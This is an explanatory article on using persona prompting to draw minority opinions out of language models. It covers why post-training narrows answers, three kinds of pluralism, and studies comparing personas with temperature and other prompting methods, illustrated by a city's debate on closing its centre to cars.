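# Using Personas to Surface Minority Opinions in Language Model Answers

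## What surfacing minority opinions means and why models omit them

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, much of it from the internet, to predict which word comes next. The result, called a base model, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude through post-training. First they fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Then annotators compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make similar answers more probable. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the annotators' judgments supply the "human preferences" that a model learns to satisfy, although clients and project managers often decide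 which values the annotators should put first.

Post-training makes models far more useful, but it also tends to leave them with one answer, or a narrow range of answers, to contested questions. These are questions that informed people disagree about and that facts alone do not settle. For example, a chatbot asked twenty times whether a city should close its centre to cars will often make much the same case each time, in different words.

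Personas are one proposed remedy. A persona is a description of a real or invented person, such as a retired bus driver who lives outside the city or a shopkeeper in the centre. In persona prompting, the model's instructions include this description and tell it to answer as that person. The practice goes back to experiments around 2022 in which models filled in surveys as imaginary voters. To look for minority opinions, a researcher puts one question to the model under many personas, collects the answers, and sets out the views that few personas gave, with the reasons, in a minority report.

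### Two meanings of "minority opinion"

A minority opinion is a view that only a small share of the people concerned hold, whatever group they belong to. People also use the phrase for the usual view within a small social group. The two can differ greatly, because some members of a group may disagree with its usual view. Suppose 10,000 adults live in the city debating its car-free centre, 400 of them have limited mobility, and opinion divides as follows.

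| View | All 10,000 adults | The 400 with limited mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Close the centre, with exemptions | 6,200 (62%) | 280 (70%) |
| Leave access as it is | 2,500 (25%) | 92 (23%) |
| Close the centre to every car | 1,000 (10%) | 20 (5%) |
| Keep it open but charge drivers | 300 (3%) | 8 (2%) |

People with limited mobility are a small group, but their usual view is also the most popular view in the city. The rarest opinion is that drivers should pay, and 292 of its 300 supporters are outside the group. A persona that described a wheelchair user and gave the view most wheelchair users hold would repeat the answer the model was likely to give anyway, and would hide the 120 people in the group who disagree with the rest of it. Sometimes a small group's usual view is also a rare one. For example, most Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, and almost nobody else does.

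In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) accept demographic labels as a way to define and audit a population but warn against assuming "a canonical group viewpoint". They also show that a correct total can hide errors about groups. In their example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose yes. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% overall but misrepresents both groups. A persona set can therefore reproduce the overall division of opinion while attributing views to the wrong groups.

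### Three goals for an answer

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three kinds of pluralism, which provide the usual vocabulary for what a model should do about disagreement. The three kinds set quite different requirements for an answer to the question about cars.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues define the window W(x) as the set of all reasonable answers to a question x, and an Overton-pluralistic response contains all of them. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. An answer to the car question would have to set out all four positions, regardless of how much support each has. People could disagree about whether 3% of a city is a significant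 swath, so someone has to decide which views count as reasonable before anyone can call an answer complete.

Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. In symbols, P_M(y | x) ≈ P_H(y | x), where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x and the right side is the share of people who give it. A single answer cannot pass or fail this test unless it states the shares outright. It only has to be drawn at random in the same proportions as the population's answers. If 100 residents put the question to the model, 62 should read the case for closing the centre with exemptions, and 3 the case for charging drivers. The other 97 would not see the rarest view, even though the model meets the requirement.

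Steerable pluralism requires a model's answer to faithfully reflect an attribute the user specifies, such as a value or a school of thought. If the user asks for access for people with limited mobility to come first, the model can give a single answer based on that priority without mentioning other positions.

Each goal has its own problems. Sorensen and colleagues note that a badly drawn Overton window creates false balance by presenting a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one, and they suggest reporting the support for each view alongside it. Matching a distribution requires choosing a population, and nobody has settled which population a general chatbot should represent. It also makes a model express a harmful opinion more often the more people hold it. Steering by broad attributes risks ignoring differences among the people who share them. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that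 one model may be unable to meet all three goals, and that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict.

Persona prompting relies on steerable pluralism, because a collection of persona answers has little value if the model cannot take up a perspective faithfully. Its goal is mostly Overton pluralism, since it aims to present every view. But calling a view a minority opinion is a claim about the share of people who hold it, and a count of personas cannot support that claim unless we know how the personas relate to a population.

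### Why asking again is not enough

The obvious alternative to personas is to ask the same question repeatedly. If a model were a perfect random sampler of the city's opinions, a view with share p would appear at least once in n answers with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the 3% view and 20 answers, that is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. A researcher would need 99 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it, since log 0.05 / log 0.97 is about 98.4.

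Real models often sharpen the distribution, making common answers even more common. A simple way to represent this is to square each share and rescale the results to add up to one. The 3% view then falls to 0.2%, and a researcher needs about 1,500 answers for the same 95% chance.

| True share of the view | Chance of appearing in 20 fair draws | Fair draws needed for 95% | Share after sharpening | Draws needed after sharpening |
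|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | over 99% | 4 | 84% | 2 |
| 25% | over 99% | 11 | 14% | 21 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 | 2.2% | 136 |
| 3% | 46% | 99 | 0.2% | about 1,500 |

Almost all the harm from the sharpening is to the rare views. The rarest view becomes about fifteen times harder to find, while the majority view rises from 62% to 84%, so someone who looks only at the majority view might think the distortion is moderate.

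The example also shows that covering all views and reproducing their proportions require different persona sets. Four personas, one for each position, would cover every view, and adding more supporters of the majority view would not improve coverage. But if those four were read as a poll, the charge on drivers would appear to have 25% support, when its real share is 3%. Reproducing the proportions takes about 100 personas, divided 62, 25, 10 and 3. A proportional set of 20 can't include the rarest view accurately, since 3% of 20 is 0.6 of a persona. Whoever writes the four-persona set must also already know what the four views are.

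### Why default answers are narrow

Squaring is an illustration, but preference training can have a similar effect. A common form rewards a model for answers that annotators like and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. After training, the ideal model gives an answer y a probability proportional to p(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where p(y) is the probability before training, r(y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose annotators slightly prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers, so that the reward includes a term α · log p(y). Among such answers, the new probability is proportional to p(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. Any positive α sharpens the distribution, and an α equal to β squares it.

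Annotators do seem to favour responses to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the responses are equally correct, according to earlier findings described in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). More data does not help, because a reward that captured the annotators' preferences perfectly would capture this one too. Models tend to be less varied than the people they imitate, but the same paper reports that some models, on some datasets, are more varied.

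The first large measurement of the effect on opinions is now dated. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to compare nine models with the American public and 60 demographic groups within it. For each question, they recorded the probability that a model assigned to every option, then measured how far that probability would have to move along the answer scale to match the human distribution. Every one of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the models was. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option.

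Santurkar and colleagues then asked whose opinion that single option represented. They artificially sharpened the human distributions, using an operation like the squaring above, and found that text-davinci-003 appeared to converge on the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which resembles a caricature of Democrats more than a sample of them. Telling the models to pretend to be a member of a group, an early form of persona prompting, brought most of them only modestly closer to that group's views. A year later, Sorensen and colleagues compared several base models with their post-trained versions and also found that post-training mostly moved answers further from those of people. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American survey answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 on a scale where zero is a perfect match. GPT-3's distance hardly changed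 on those questions, and its post-trained version was closer to human answers on a personality questionnaire.

More recent work has tried to find the stage of post-training at which the variety disappears. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One line of models, Think, was trained on the worked reasoning of only two other models and lost 62% of the base model's variety at the fine-tuning stage, before any preference training. Another, Instruct, was trained on broader data and lost 38% at fine-tuning and a further 23% at preference training. In the end, the two kept similar shares of the original variety, 38% for Think and 34% for Instruct.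 Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% but were much less accurate.

Preference training is thus only part of the cause, and the source of the fine-tuning examples also matters a good deal. This may explain why other work reports a different pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training removed it, leaving 40 to 79% of questions on one test with answers that all had the same meaning. In the Olmo experiments, the loss was easy to overlook because word choice stayed as varied or became more varied while the meanings converged. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, the Think models lost 78% of their variety in meaning.

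Models seem to omit minority opinions mainly for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model can often describe roughly how opinion divides on a question, but when it answers the question many times in separate calls, its answers do not follow that division. The paper traces the failure to post-training and finds it in the model's raw probabilities, so users can do little to correct it by adjusting the randomness settings.

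### Sameness across models

Asking several models the same question may not recover much variety, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models sometimes produced identical sentences.

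These numbers are less alarming once the shared prompt is taken into account. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which alone raises their similarity. Using answers from the original study, they found that pairs expressing different ideas in reply to the same prompt had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that about 20 to 32% of such pairs passed the 0.8 mark. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so a real effect remained after this adjustment.

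Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which Jiang and colleagues had asked for a metaphor about time and described two clusters of replies, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In a fresh set of 750 replies, Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5%, followed by a long tail of rarer images such as a pickpocket or a glacier. This tail matters for minority opinions because a better prompt may bring forward rare answers that already turn up under an ordinary one. Their reworded prompts lowered the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used cannot fix the collapse in variety on its own. Their evidence comes mainly from switching off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which recovered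 none of the variety, and it does not tell us much about prompts that ask for different perspectives.

Agreement between models looks less uniform on moral questions than on metaphors. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models and found high overall agreement in their verdicts (0.781 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The disagreements clustered in cases that philosophers also dispute, such as torture to stop a ticking bomb. Combining several models may therefore recover some disagreement on the questions where it is wanted, although five verdicts are a small sample of human opinion.

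Jiang and colleagues had no human comparison, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They showed 15,000 people in five countries everyday chatbot requests, each with four possible responses, some of which leaned towards opposite values: traditional or secular, and economic and physical security or self-expression. People in every country varied widely on these dimensions. The 21 models that received the same requests in English almost always gave secular and self-expressive responses, a combination that matched only 41% of the individual human scores. Another model did the judging and agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 to 91% of the time, so the 41% may not be exact, but the gap is too large for judging errors to explain.

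This study also points to a cause that comes before annotators choose. They usually pick from up to four answers that a model has written. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four, on average, included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one that put security first. In the other sets, an annotator who would have preferred such an answer could not choose one, so that preference was missing from the data. When the researchers asked a model for four responses "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%, so models could already write these answers.

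### Whether the variety is really lost

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) make the main argument that the loss is smaller than it appears. They compared the base and chat versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two sets of open-ended questions, one of which consisted of 434 controversial questions. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers resembled one another about twice as much as the base model's did. They were also far more helpful and much longer, averaging 412 words against 37. When the base model's answers contained material that the chat model's left out, it mostly came from low-quality answers, such as irrelevant text or stray computer code.

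They also sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, and which one it gave varied between tries. The chat model consistently gave mostly answers that covered both sides. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, which Lake and colleagues adopt, distributional pluralism had fallen and Overton pluralism had risen. If this holds generally, much of the case for personas disappears, because readers can already see in one answer what used to take many samples.

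Karouzos and colleagues tested part of this argument on tasks with checkable answers, where they could separate the variety lost by removing mistakes from the variety lost among correct answers. Loss among correct answers made up more than 80% of the total when models followed formatting instructions, around 60% in mathematics, and less than 10% on one programming test. This calculation is not possible for contested questions, because nobody can mark a view as an error and exclude it. The researchers add that a spread of answers differs from a range of viewpoints, and that their measures cannot show which perspectives were lost.

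The conclusions of Lake and colleagues also rest on small models and two English datasets, and they left out the survey-style questions on which Santurkar and colleagues had found the collapse. They could not detect views that the base model never produced. For rare views, the most important limit is the category "both", which suits questions with two sides, because many contested questions have more. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, collected arguments on 100 controversial topics from the debate site Kialo and had between 4 and 18 distinct ones for each topic. Newer models still tend to weigh two sides. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put models through political role-play, and most of them argued both ways and then settled on a compromise. On the city's question, such an answer might make the case for closing the centre and the case for leaving it open, and then recommend closure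 with exemptions. It would count as "both" and end on the majority view, but it would leave out the opinion of the 300 people who want drivers to pay.

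## Deciding whether personas work better than simpler instructions

Questioning twenty personas takes twenty requests, and someone has to write the personas first. A user who wants rarer answers to the car question has simpler options: raise the model's randomness setting, tell it to consider diverse views, have it list the criteria on which people differ, or ask for several deliberately different answers in one reply. If one of these finds as many views as a set of personas, the personas are wasted effort. The most direct evidence comes from two studies from the summer of 2026. One compared personas with some of the simpler methods on contested questions but had no human answers, while the other had human answers only about books.

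### What the cheaper methods can do

The randomness setting is called temperature. Before a model picks its next word, the software raises each candidate word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them less even. If each opinion were a single word, a temperature of 2 would exactly undo the squaring in the city example and bring the probability of the charge on drivers from 0.2% back to 3%. But an opinion takes many words to express, and a high temperature makes the choice of every word more random, even where only one word makes sense.

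Raising the temperature offers little room to make a model's answers more varied. In a test on generating ideas, *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23. At 2.0, much of the text was garbled. The newer gpt-5.6-sol doesn't let users set a temperature.

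Asking the model to list criteria is more promising. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, asked models for as many opinions as possible on a statement "from different people". Each opinion had to include a verdict, a reason, and criteria, which were a few words naming what mattered to that person, such as "privacy" or "trust". On the car question, the criteria might be trade, clean air and fairness to people who can't drive. The researchers compared this prompt with the same prompt without the criteria, and measured how much the reasons differed in meaning.

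On 500 statements about social norms, the criteria raised GPT-3's score from 0.19 to 0.27 but GPT-4's only from 0.388 to 0.392. Without a worked example in the prompt, the criteria lowered GPT-4's score from 0.32 to 0.29. The weaker models mostly benefited more, so current models may gain little from the criteria themselves.

Hayati and colleagues also had crowdworkers write opinions on some of the same statements. For each side of a statement, GPT-4's opinions touched on about 8 distinct criteria and the crowdworkers' on 9 to 11. A single person usually produced fewer than GPT-4, but two people together could match it. Among the most frequent criteria, GPT-4's matched the crowdworkers' only 46% of the time for agreeing opinions and 40% for disagreeing ones, even though GPT-4 had extracted the criteria from the crowdworkers' text, which should have favoured its own vocabulary. A model can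 apparently produce about as many considerations as people do and still leave out many of theirs.

Both versions of this prompt ask for several answers, which may be the most useful part. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a similar request without personas produced many more traditional answers. Asking the model to attach a probability to each answer seems to add little, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did about as well as simply asking for all the answers.

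One earlier study compared personas with simpler methods, and personas did worse, but the result is better evidence about which personas to use than about whether to use them. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) put disputed social norms to four models in English, Chinese and Japanese, and translated the answers back. These answers varied more than those produced by raising the temperature or by using English-speaking personas. However, the researchers had deliberately kept culture out of those personas, while the multilingual prompts told the model that it was, for example, a Chinese-speaking assistant. A fuller version of the multilingual prompts added a name, a birthplace and a favourite food, which amounts to a persona. Changing the language alone had not helped in preliminary tests.

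### Measuring the spread of opinions

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, ran a much larger comparison, with about 300,000 responses. The 100 questions came from real chatbot conversations and covered subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. Yao put them to seven models in March and April 2026: DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3.6 Plus. Several of these are small or fast versions of their makers' models, and Yao switched off step-by-step reasoning where it was optional.

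Comparing whole responses would mix up differences in opinion with differences in format, so Yao first had another model, DeepSeek v3.2, break each response into single opinions. The model kept any statement that someone could agree or disagree with, and discarded plain facts, practical tips, self-descriptions and empty hedges such as "it's complex". Yao checked 398 of the extracted opinions by hand and accepted 98% of them.

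A further program turned every opinion into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. Yao's main measure, mean pairwise distance, is the average distance between all pairs of these lists:

MPD = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Here N is the number of opinions, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A set of identical opinions scores zero.

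Suppose that two residents with the same position are at distance 0 and two with different positions are at distance 1. The average distance across the whole city is then 0.54. If nobody favoured charging drivers, it would fall only to 0.51. If the other three positions were also equally common, it would rise to 0.67. A set of answers can therefore have a higher average distance than the city and still lack its rarest opinion.

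Yao's other main measure is better suited to finding missing views. Yao groups similar opinions into clusters and calculates the share of clusters in one condition that have no close match in another. Some mismatches occur by chance. When Yao split one set of plain answers into random halves, 29% of the clusters in one half had no match in the other, so only a share well above 29% suggests a real difference.

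### Occupations, demographics and cheap instructions

Yao described the same 20 invented people at four levels of detail and added a fifth condition with no persona. In the simplest version of the experiment, each persona answered each question once, without seeing the other answers. The scores below are averages across the seven models.

| Level | What the model is told | Mean pairwise distance |
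|---|---|---|
| None | That it is a helpful assistant | 0.599 |
| Role | An occupation | 0.659 |
| Basic | Name, age, race, gender, occupation and location | 0.652 |
| Mid | Also education, income, marital status, religion and politics | 0.655 |
| Pro | Also a life story of about 150 words | 0.672 |

Most of the gain in diversity came from the occupation. Adding demographic details made three models' answers less diverse, and on GPT-5.4-mini it erased more than 90% of the occupation's gain. Yao suggests that an occupation calls up a broad range of associations, while a combination of demographic labels narrows the answers to a stereotype. The wording of the prompts may explain the result instead. As Yao prints them, the occupation prompt ends with "Respond from that perspective" and the demographic prompt doesn't, so the comparison changes both the persona details and the instruction.

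Yao tested four low-cost methods against the same baseline. Six models had enough data for a comparison, though one of them, Kimi K2.5, had no temperature result.

| Change to the plain prompt | Average gain in mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.002 |
| A list of ways in which respondents vary, such as age and income | 0.002 |
| "Please consider diverse perspectives when responding" | 0.007 |
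| One of five personality descriptions | 0.025 |
| One of 20 occupations | 0.064 |

The occupations gained about 2.5 times as much as the best simpler method and about nine times as much as the request for diverse perspectives. However, the best simpler method told the model, for instance, that it was "skeptical, independent-minded", which is already a minimal persona. The temperature test was mild, and Yao did not test the two most promising simpler methods, criteria lists and several different answers in one reply. The study shows that personas work better than a vague instruction, but not that they work better than a good one.

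The gain from personas also looks smaller to someone who simply wants to collect views, because persona answers contain fewer opinions. On average, 20 plain answers contained 338 opinions, while answers from the 20 most detailed personas contained 204. Yao corrected for this by comparing equal-sized samples of opinions, and the detailed personas then produced 13 to 61% more clusters. That is the right way to compare diversity, but a user who collects 20 answers keeps every opinion in them. Without the correction, the plain answers contained an average of 111 clusters per question and the occupation personas' answers contained 132, though on DeepSeek and Llama the plain answers contained more.

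The persona answers also left out some opinions found in the plain answers. On average, 47% of the clusters in the plain answers had no match among the answers from occupation personas, well above the 29% expected by chance. It therefore makes sense to keep the plain answers and add the persona answers to them.

Yao concludes that adding personas is better than adding detail to existing ones. Going from 5 to 20 personas hardly changed the mean distance but added many new clusters. When Yao randomly divided the 20 most detailed personas into groups of five, 59 to 82% of one group's clusters, depending on the model, had no match in another group. Some of that is chance, because five answers contain only about 50 opinions and small samples overlap less. By a different measure of what one set adds to another, new personas contributed about as much as extra detail did. Adding personas still seems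 the better choice, because detail takes work to write and sometimes reduced diversity.

A small human check raises a different doubt, which is that the automatic distance measure may count biographical detail as well as opinions. Yao showed 27 people pairs of answers and asked which contained the broader range of viewpoints. They chose the occupation persona over the basic demographic one in 38% of judgments and the reverse in 29%, a difference that could be chance. They also tended to prefer the occupation to the full life story, 44% to 27%, although the life stories had the higher mean distance on most models. Yao had told them not to count biographical detail as a viewpoint, but the automatic measure does not exclude it. A teacher's answer about classrooms is far from a nurse's answer about wards even if both reach the same conclusion. The check did not include answers written without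 a persona, so no human reader has confirmed that the largest gain, from no persona to an occupation, consists of new opinions.

### Follow-up questions and group discussion

Yao also varied the format of the exchange. In repeated questioning, each persona answered and then received the neutral prompt "What else do you think about this topic?" twice. In group discussion, five personas took part in three rounds and could read one another's responses. The averages below cover the six models with complete data.

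| Exchange | No persona | Occupation | Full life story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 0.603 | 0.667 | 0.684 |
| Repeated questioning | 0.655 | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| Group discussion | 0.642 | 0.709 | 0.717 |

Asking a plain chatbot twice what else it thinks (0.655) achieved about four-fifths of the gain from giving it an occupation, which is the most useful result here for anyone choosing a low-cost method. Yao doesn't class this method as low-cost, but it needs no personas and took 15 responses per question instead of 20. On all six models, those 15 responses contained more clusters than the 20 occupations' separate answers, before any correction for the number of opinions. Personas still added a similar amount on top of the follow-up questions, so the two work well together.

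Personas helped least in group discussion. With equal samples, going from no persona to a full life story increased the number of clusters by 82% under repeated questioning, 46% in separate calls, and 15% in groups. In groups, the personas tended to settle on a shared account. When asked why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women, for example, they converged on childhood, then the media, then education as the remedy.

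Telling the personas to disagree did not help. In a follow-up test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the mean distance (higher is better) was 0.723 with a neutral instruction and 0.716 with an instruction to seek disagreement. Telling the personas to add positions nobody had mentioned gave 0.680, slightly worse than the 0.690 from telling them to seek agreement. The personas produced more opinions, but many were variants of points already made. Group structure also matters. In tests on generating ideas, *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that groups with a leader produced less varied ideas than groups without one at all three temperatures tested.

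Discussion led to different opinions, though. On average, 79% of clusters had no match between repeated questioning and group discussion. Yao recommends running both and merging the results. The 29% baseline comes from plain answers, which repeat one another more than persona answers do, so the real difference is probably smaller than the gap between 29% and 79%.

All of these results measure spread, and Yao did not compare them with human opinion. Yao acknowledges that the measures could even give high scores to implausible or irrelevant answers. Some questions, such as "What's wrong with capitalism?", also ask for only one side, so a wide spread in the answers may mean many reasons for a single position.

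### Points and perspectives in book reviews

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, did have human reviews to compare against. They took 100 popular books from the review site Goodreads and 1,500 human reviews of each, all written by 2017, before chatbots could have produced them. Five models wrote 100 reviews of every book in each of three conditions: a temperature of 0.7, a temperature of 1.5, and personas from an existing collection, with one review per persona. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, a small version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, and OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

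The researchers scored the reviews at two levels, points and perspectives. They treated each sentence as a point and grouped the sentences from 1,000 human reviews of each book into clusters, such as remarks on how long the author takes to write. Coverage of points is the share of these clusters that appear at least once in the generated reviews. The researchers then counted how many of each review's sentences fell into each cluster and used these counts to sort the reviews into five groups per book, which they call perspectives because each represents a typical mix of points. They used the other 500 human reviews of each book as a check.

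| Model | Points: T = 0.7 | Points: T = 1.5 | Points: personas | Perspectives: T = 0.7 | Perspectives: T = 1.5 | Perspectives: personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4% | 51.9% | 65.5% | 35.9% | 40.8% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 76.1% | 92.2% | 31.7% | 36.4% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8% | 76.9% | 97.9% | 28.5% | 29.1% | 33.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7% | 83.8% | 75.6% | 43.4% | 51.6% | 39.5% |
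| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3% | 74.4% | 69.1% | 38.4% | 44.7% | 44.4% |

With personas, Gemini's reviews mentioned almost every point that people made, but covered only a third of the perspectives, while the held-out human reviews covered 97.6%. On average, Gemini's reviews of a book fell into 1.6 of the five groups, and people's reviews fell into 4.9.

The two results are compatible because a point counts as covered if a single review out of 100 mentions it. A hundred residents could together mention trade, air quality, wheelchair access and the cost of parking, and still nearly all weigh them the same way. Personas seem to be good at adding an occasional unusual remark and much worse at producing someone with different priorities.

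In Majer and colleagues' tests on two OLMo models, raising the temperature covered more points and more perspectives than using personas did. On the smaller model, personas covered fewer perspectives than even the ordinary prompt. These results contradict the paper's claim that personas beat temperature "across all models and metrics". Elsewhere, the researchers acknowledge that temperature had more influence on these models, and they suggest that the ability to use personas well emerges in larger ones. Size can't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than the bigger OLMo model and gained 28 percentage points from personas.

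The star ratings show the same problem more simply. People gave these books an average of 3.5 stars, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Personas lowered GPT-4.1 mini's average from 4.1 to 3.5, almost exactly the human figure, but raised its standard deviation only from 0.6 to 0.7, so the views of readers who loved or hated a book were still largely missing.

The figures for perspectives are less certain than those for points. The choice of five groups is arbitrary, and the profiles count sentences, so review length may affect them. People write anything from two lines to an essay, while a model's reviews tend to have a similar length and structure, so part of the gap may come from how people and models write reviews. The star ratings are also too narrow, and this objection doesn't apply to them.

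### From books to political and moral questions

It is hard to say whether personas would do better or worse on politics than on reviews of *Twilight*. They may help more on politics, because a shopkeeper in the city centre has an obvious stake in a ban on cars but no particular reason to like or dislike *Twilight*. But the review prompt required a rating, so the model had to take a position, whereas models asked about politics often argue both sides and recommend a compromise.

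*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on personas as mixed. It cites earlier findings that personas work better where people largely agree than where opinions differ substantially. If that holds generally, results on book reviews may overstate how well personas work on contested questions.

The age of the models also matters. Majer and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Yao's included later generations from some of the same companies. Yao's results suggest that a persona still widens the range of answers newer models give, but the study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the gap in perspectives has closed.

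The method also carries over imperfectly from book reviews to the car question. To test their clusters, Majer and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 five sentences and had it pick out the one that came from a different cluster. It succeeded between 72% and 95% of the time, against 20% by chance, so most clusters have a recognisable subject. But one cluster contained both "Read this book before you die" and a complaint that the book did not deserve its place on lists of the best, which are opposing views of the book's reputation. This is a small error for a book review, but on the car question, "drivers should pay" and "drivers should not have to pay" could end up in the same cluster. A set of answers that only rejected the charge would then count as having covered that cluster.

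## Choosing and writing the personas

In Yao's experiments, naming an occupation produced most of the variety that personas added. A minority report should also contain views that people actually hold, and whether it does depends partly on the information used to write the personas. A researcher can give the model only a job title and let it fill in the rest, or give it the transcript of a two-hour interview with a real person. The table compares six common types of information.

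| Material | How to build it | Cost | Disagreements it can reach | Disagreements it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Name a job and ask for that perspective | Almost nothing | Clashes of practical interest, such as deliveries against quiet streets | Colleagues who disagree |
| Demographic attributes | Sample age, sex, education and so on from a census or survey | Little, since the data are often public | Differences between the averages of social groups | Differences within those groups |
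| Stated values | Write down what the person puts first | Little, apart from finding out which values matter | Clashes of principle between people in similar circumstances | Views that rest on values nobody listed |
| Past survey answers | Copy a real respondent's answers to other questions | Little if the survey exists, a lot if not | Combinations of attitudes that people really hold | Matters outside the questionnaire |
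| Generated life story | Have a model write an autobiography | Computing time | Views that come from particular experiences | Lives that the model rarely writes about |
| Real interview | Record and transcribe a conversation | Tens of dollars per person | Reasons and circumstances that no questionnaire anticipates | People who refuse interviews |

The same person can look quite different in different materials. Here are three descriptions of an invented plumber, written for the question of whether the city should close its centre to cars.

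| Material | Text in the model's instructions |
|---|---|
| Demographic attributes | You are a 52-year-old married man. You left school at 16, work as a self-employed plumber, earn an average income and live in an outer district. |
| Past survey answers | You agree that people who use a public service should pay for it. You are very worried about air pollution. You disagree that the council should ban things that harm only some residents. You drive to work every day. |
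| Life story | I've fitted boilers here for thirty years. My daughter grew up with asthma two streets from the ring road, so nobody needs to tell me about the air. But I can't carry a boiler on a tram. I'd sooner pay for something than hear that I can't have it. |

Given the first description, a model would probably guess that the plumber opposes any restriction because he needs his van. The survey answers make the city's rarest view, that drivers should pay, fairly easy to infer, and the life story makes it almost explicit. Adding more relevant opinions to a persona makes the model more likely to produce a rare view, but more of that view then comes from whoever wrote the persona. The survey answers are evidence that somebody thinks this way if a real plumber gave them, but not if a researcher or a model made them up.

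### The limit on demographic personas

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used human data alone to measure how well personal attributes predict people's judgments. They took ten datasets in which several people had judged the same texts, for example on how toxic, polite or ironic they were, and fitted a linear regression that predicted each judgment from the attributes of the person who made it, with a separate baseline for every text. The attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in judgments. The highest figure came from a dataset that also recorded attitudes and behaviour. Among datasets with only basic demographics, the highest was 9.7%.

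This share works as a ceiling because of how variation divides up. If Y is a person's answer and X is the description in the persona, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first term on the right is the variation between the average answers of people with different descriptions. The second is the disagreement among people who share a description. The share explained is the first term divided by the total. If every persona gives the average answer of the people it describes, the personas together can reproduce only the first term. With a share of 10%, the standard deviation of their answers would be about a third of the standard deviation of human answers, since the square root of 0.1 is 0.32.

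The city example shows how small the share can be. Support for closing the centre with exemptions is 70% among people with limited mobility and about 62% among everyone else. A newspaper might report that difference, but knowing whether residents have limited mobility explains only about 0.1% of the variation in who supports the plan, because the group is 4% of the city and most of the disagreement is within each group.

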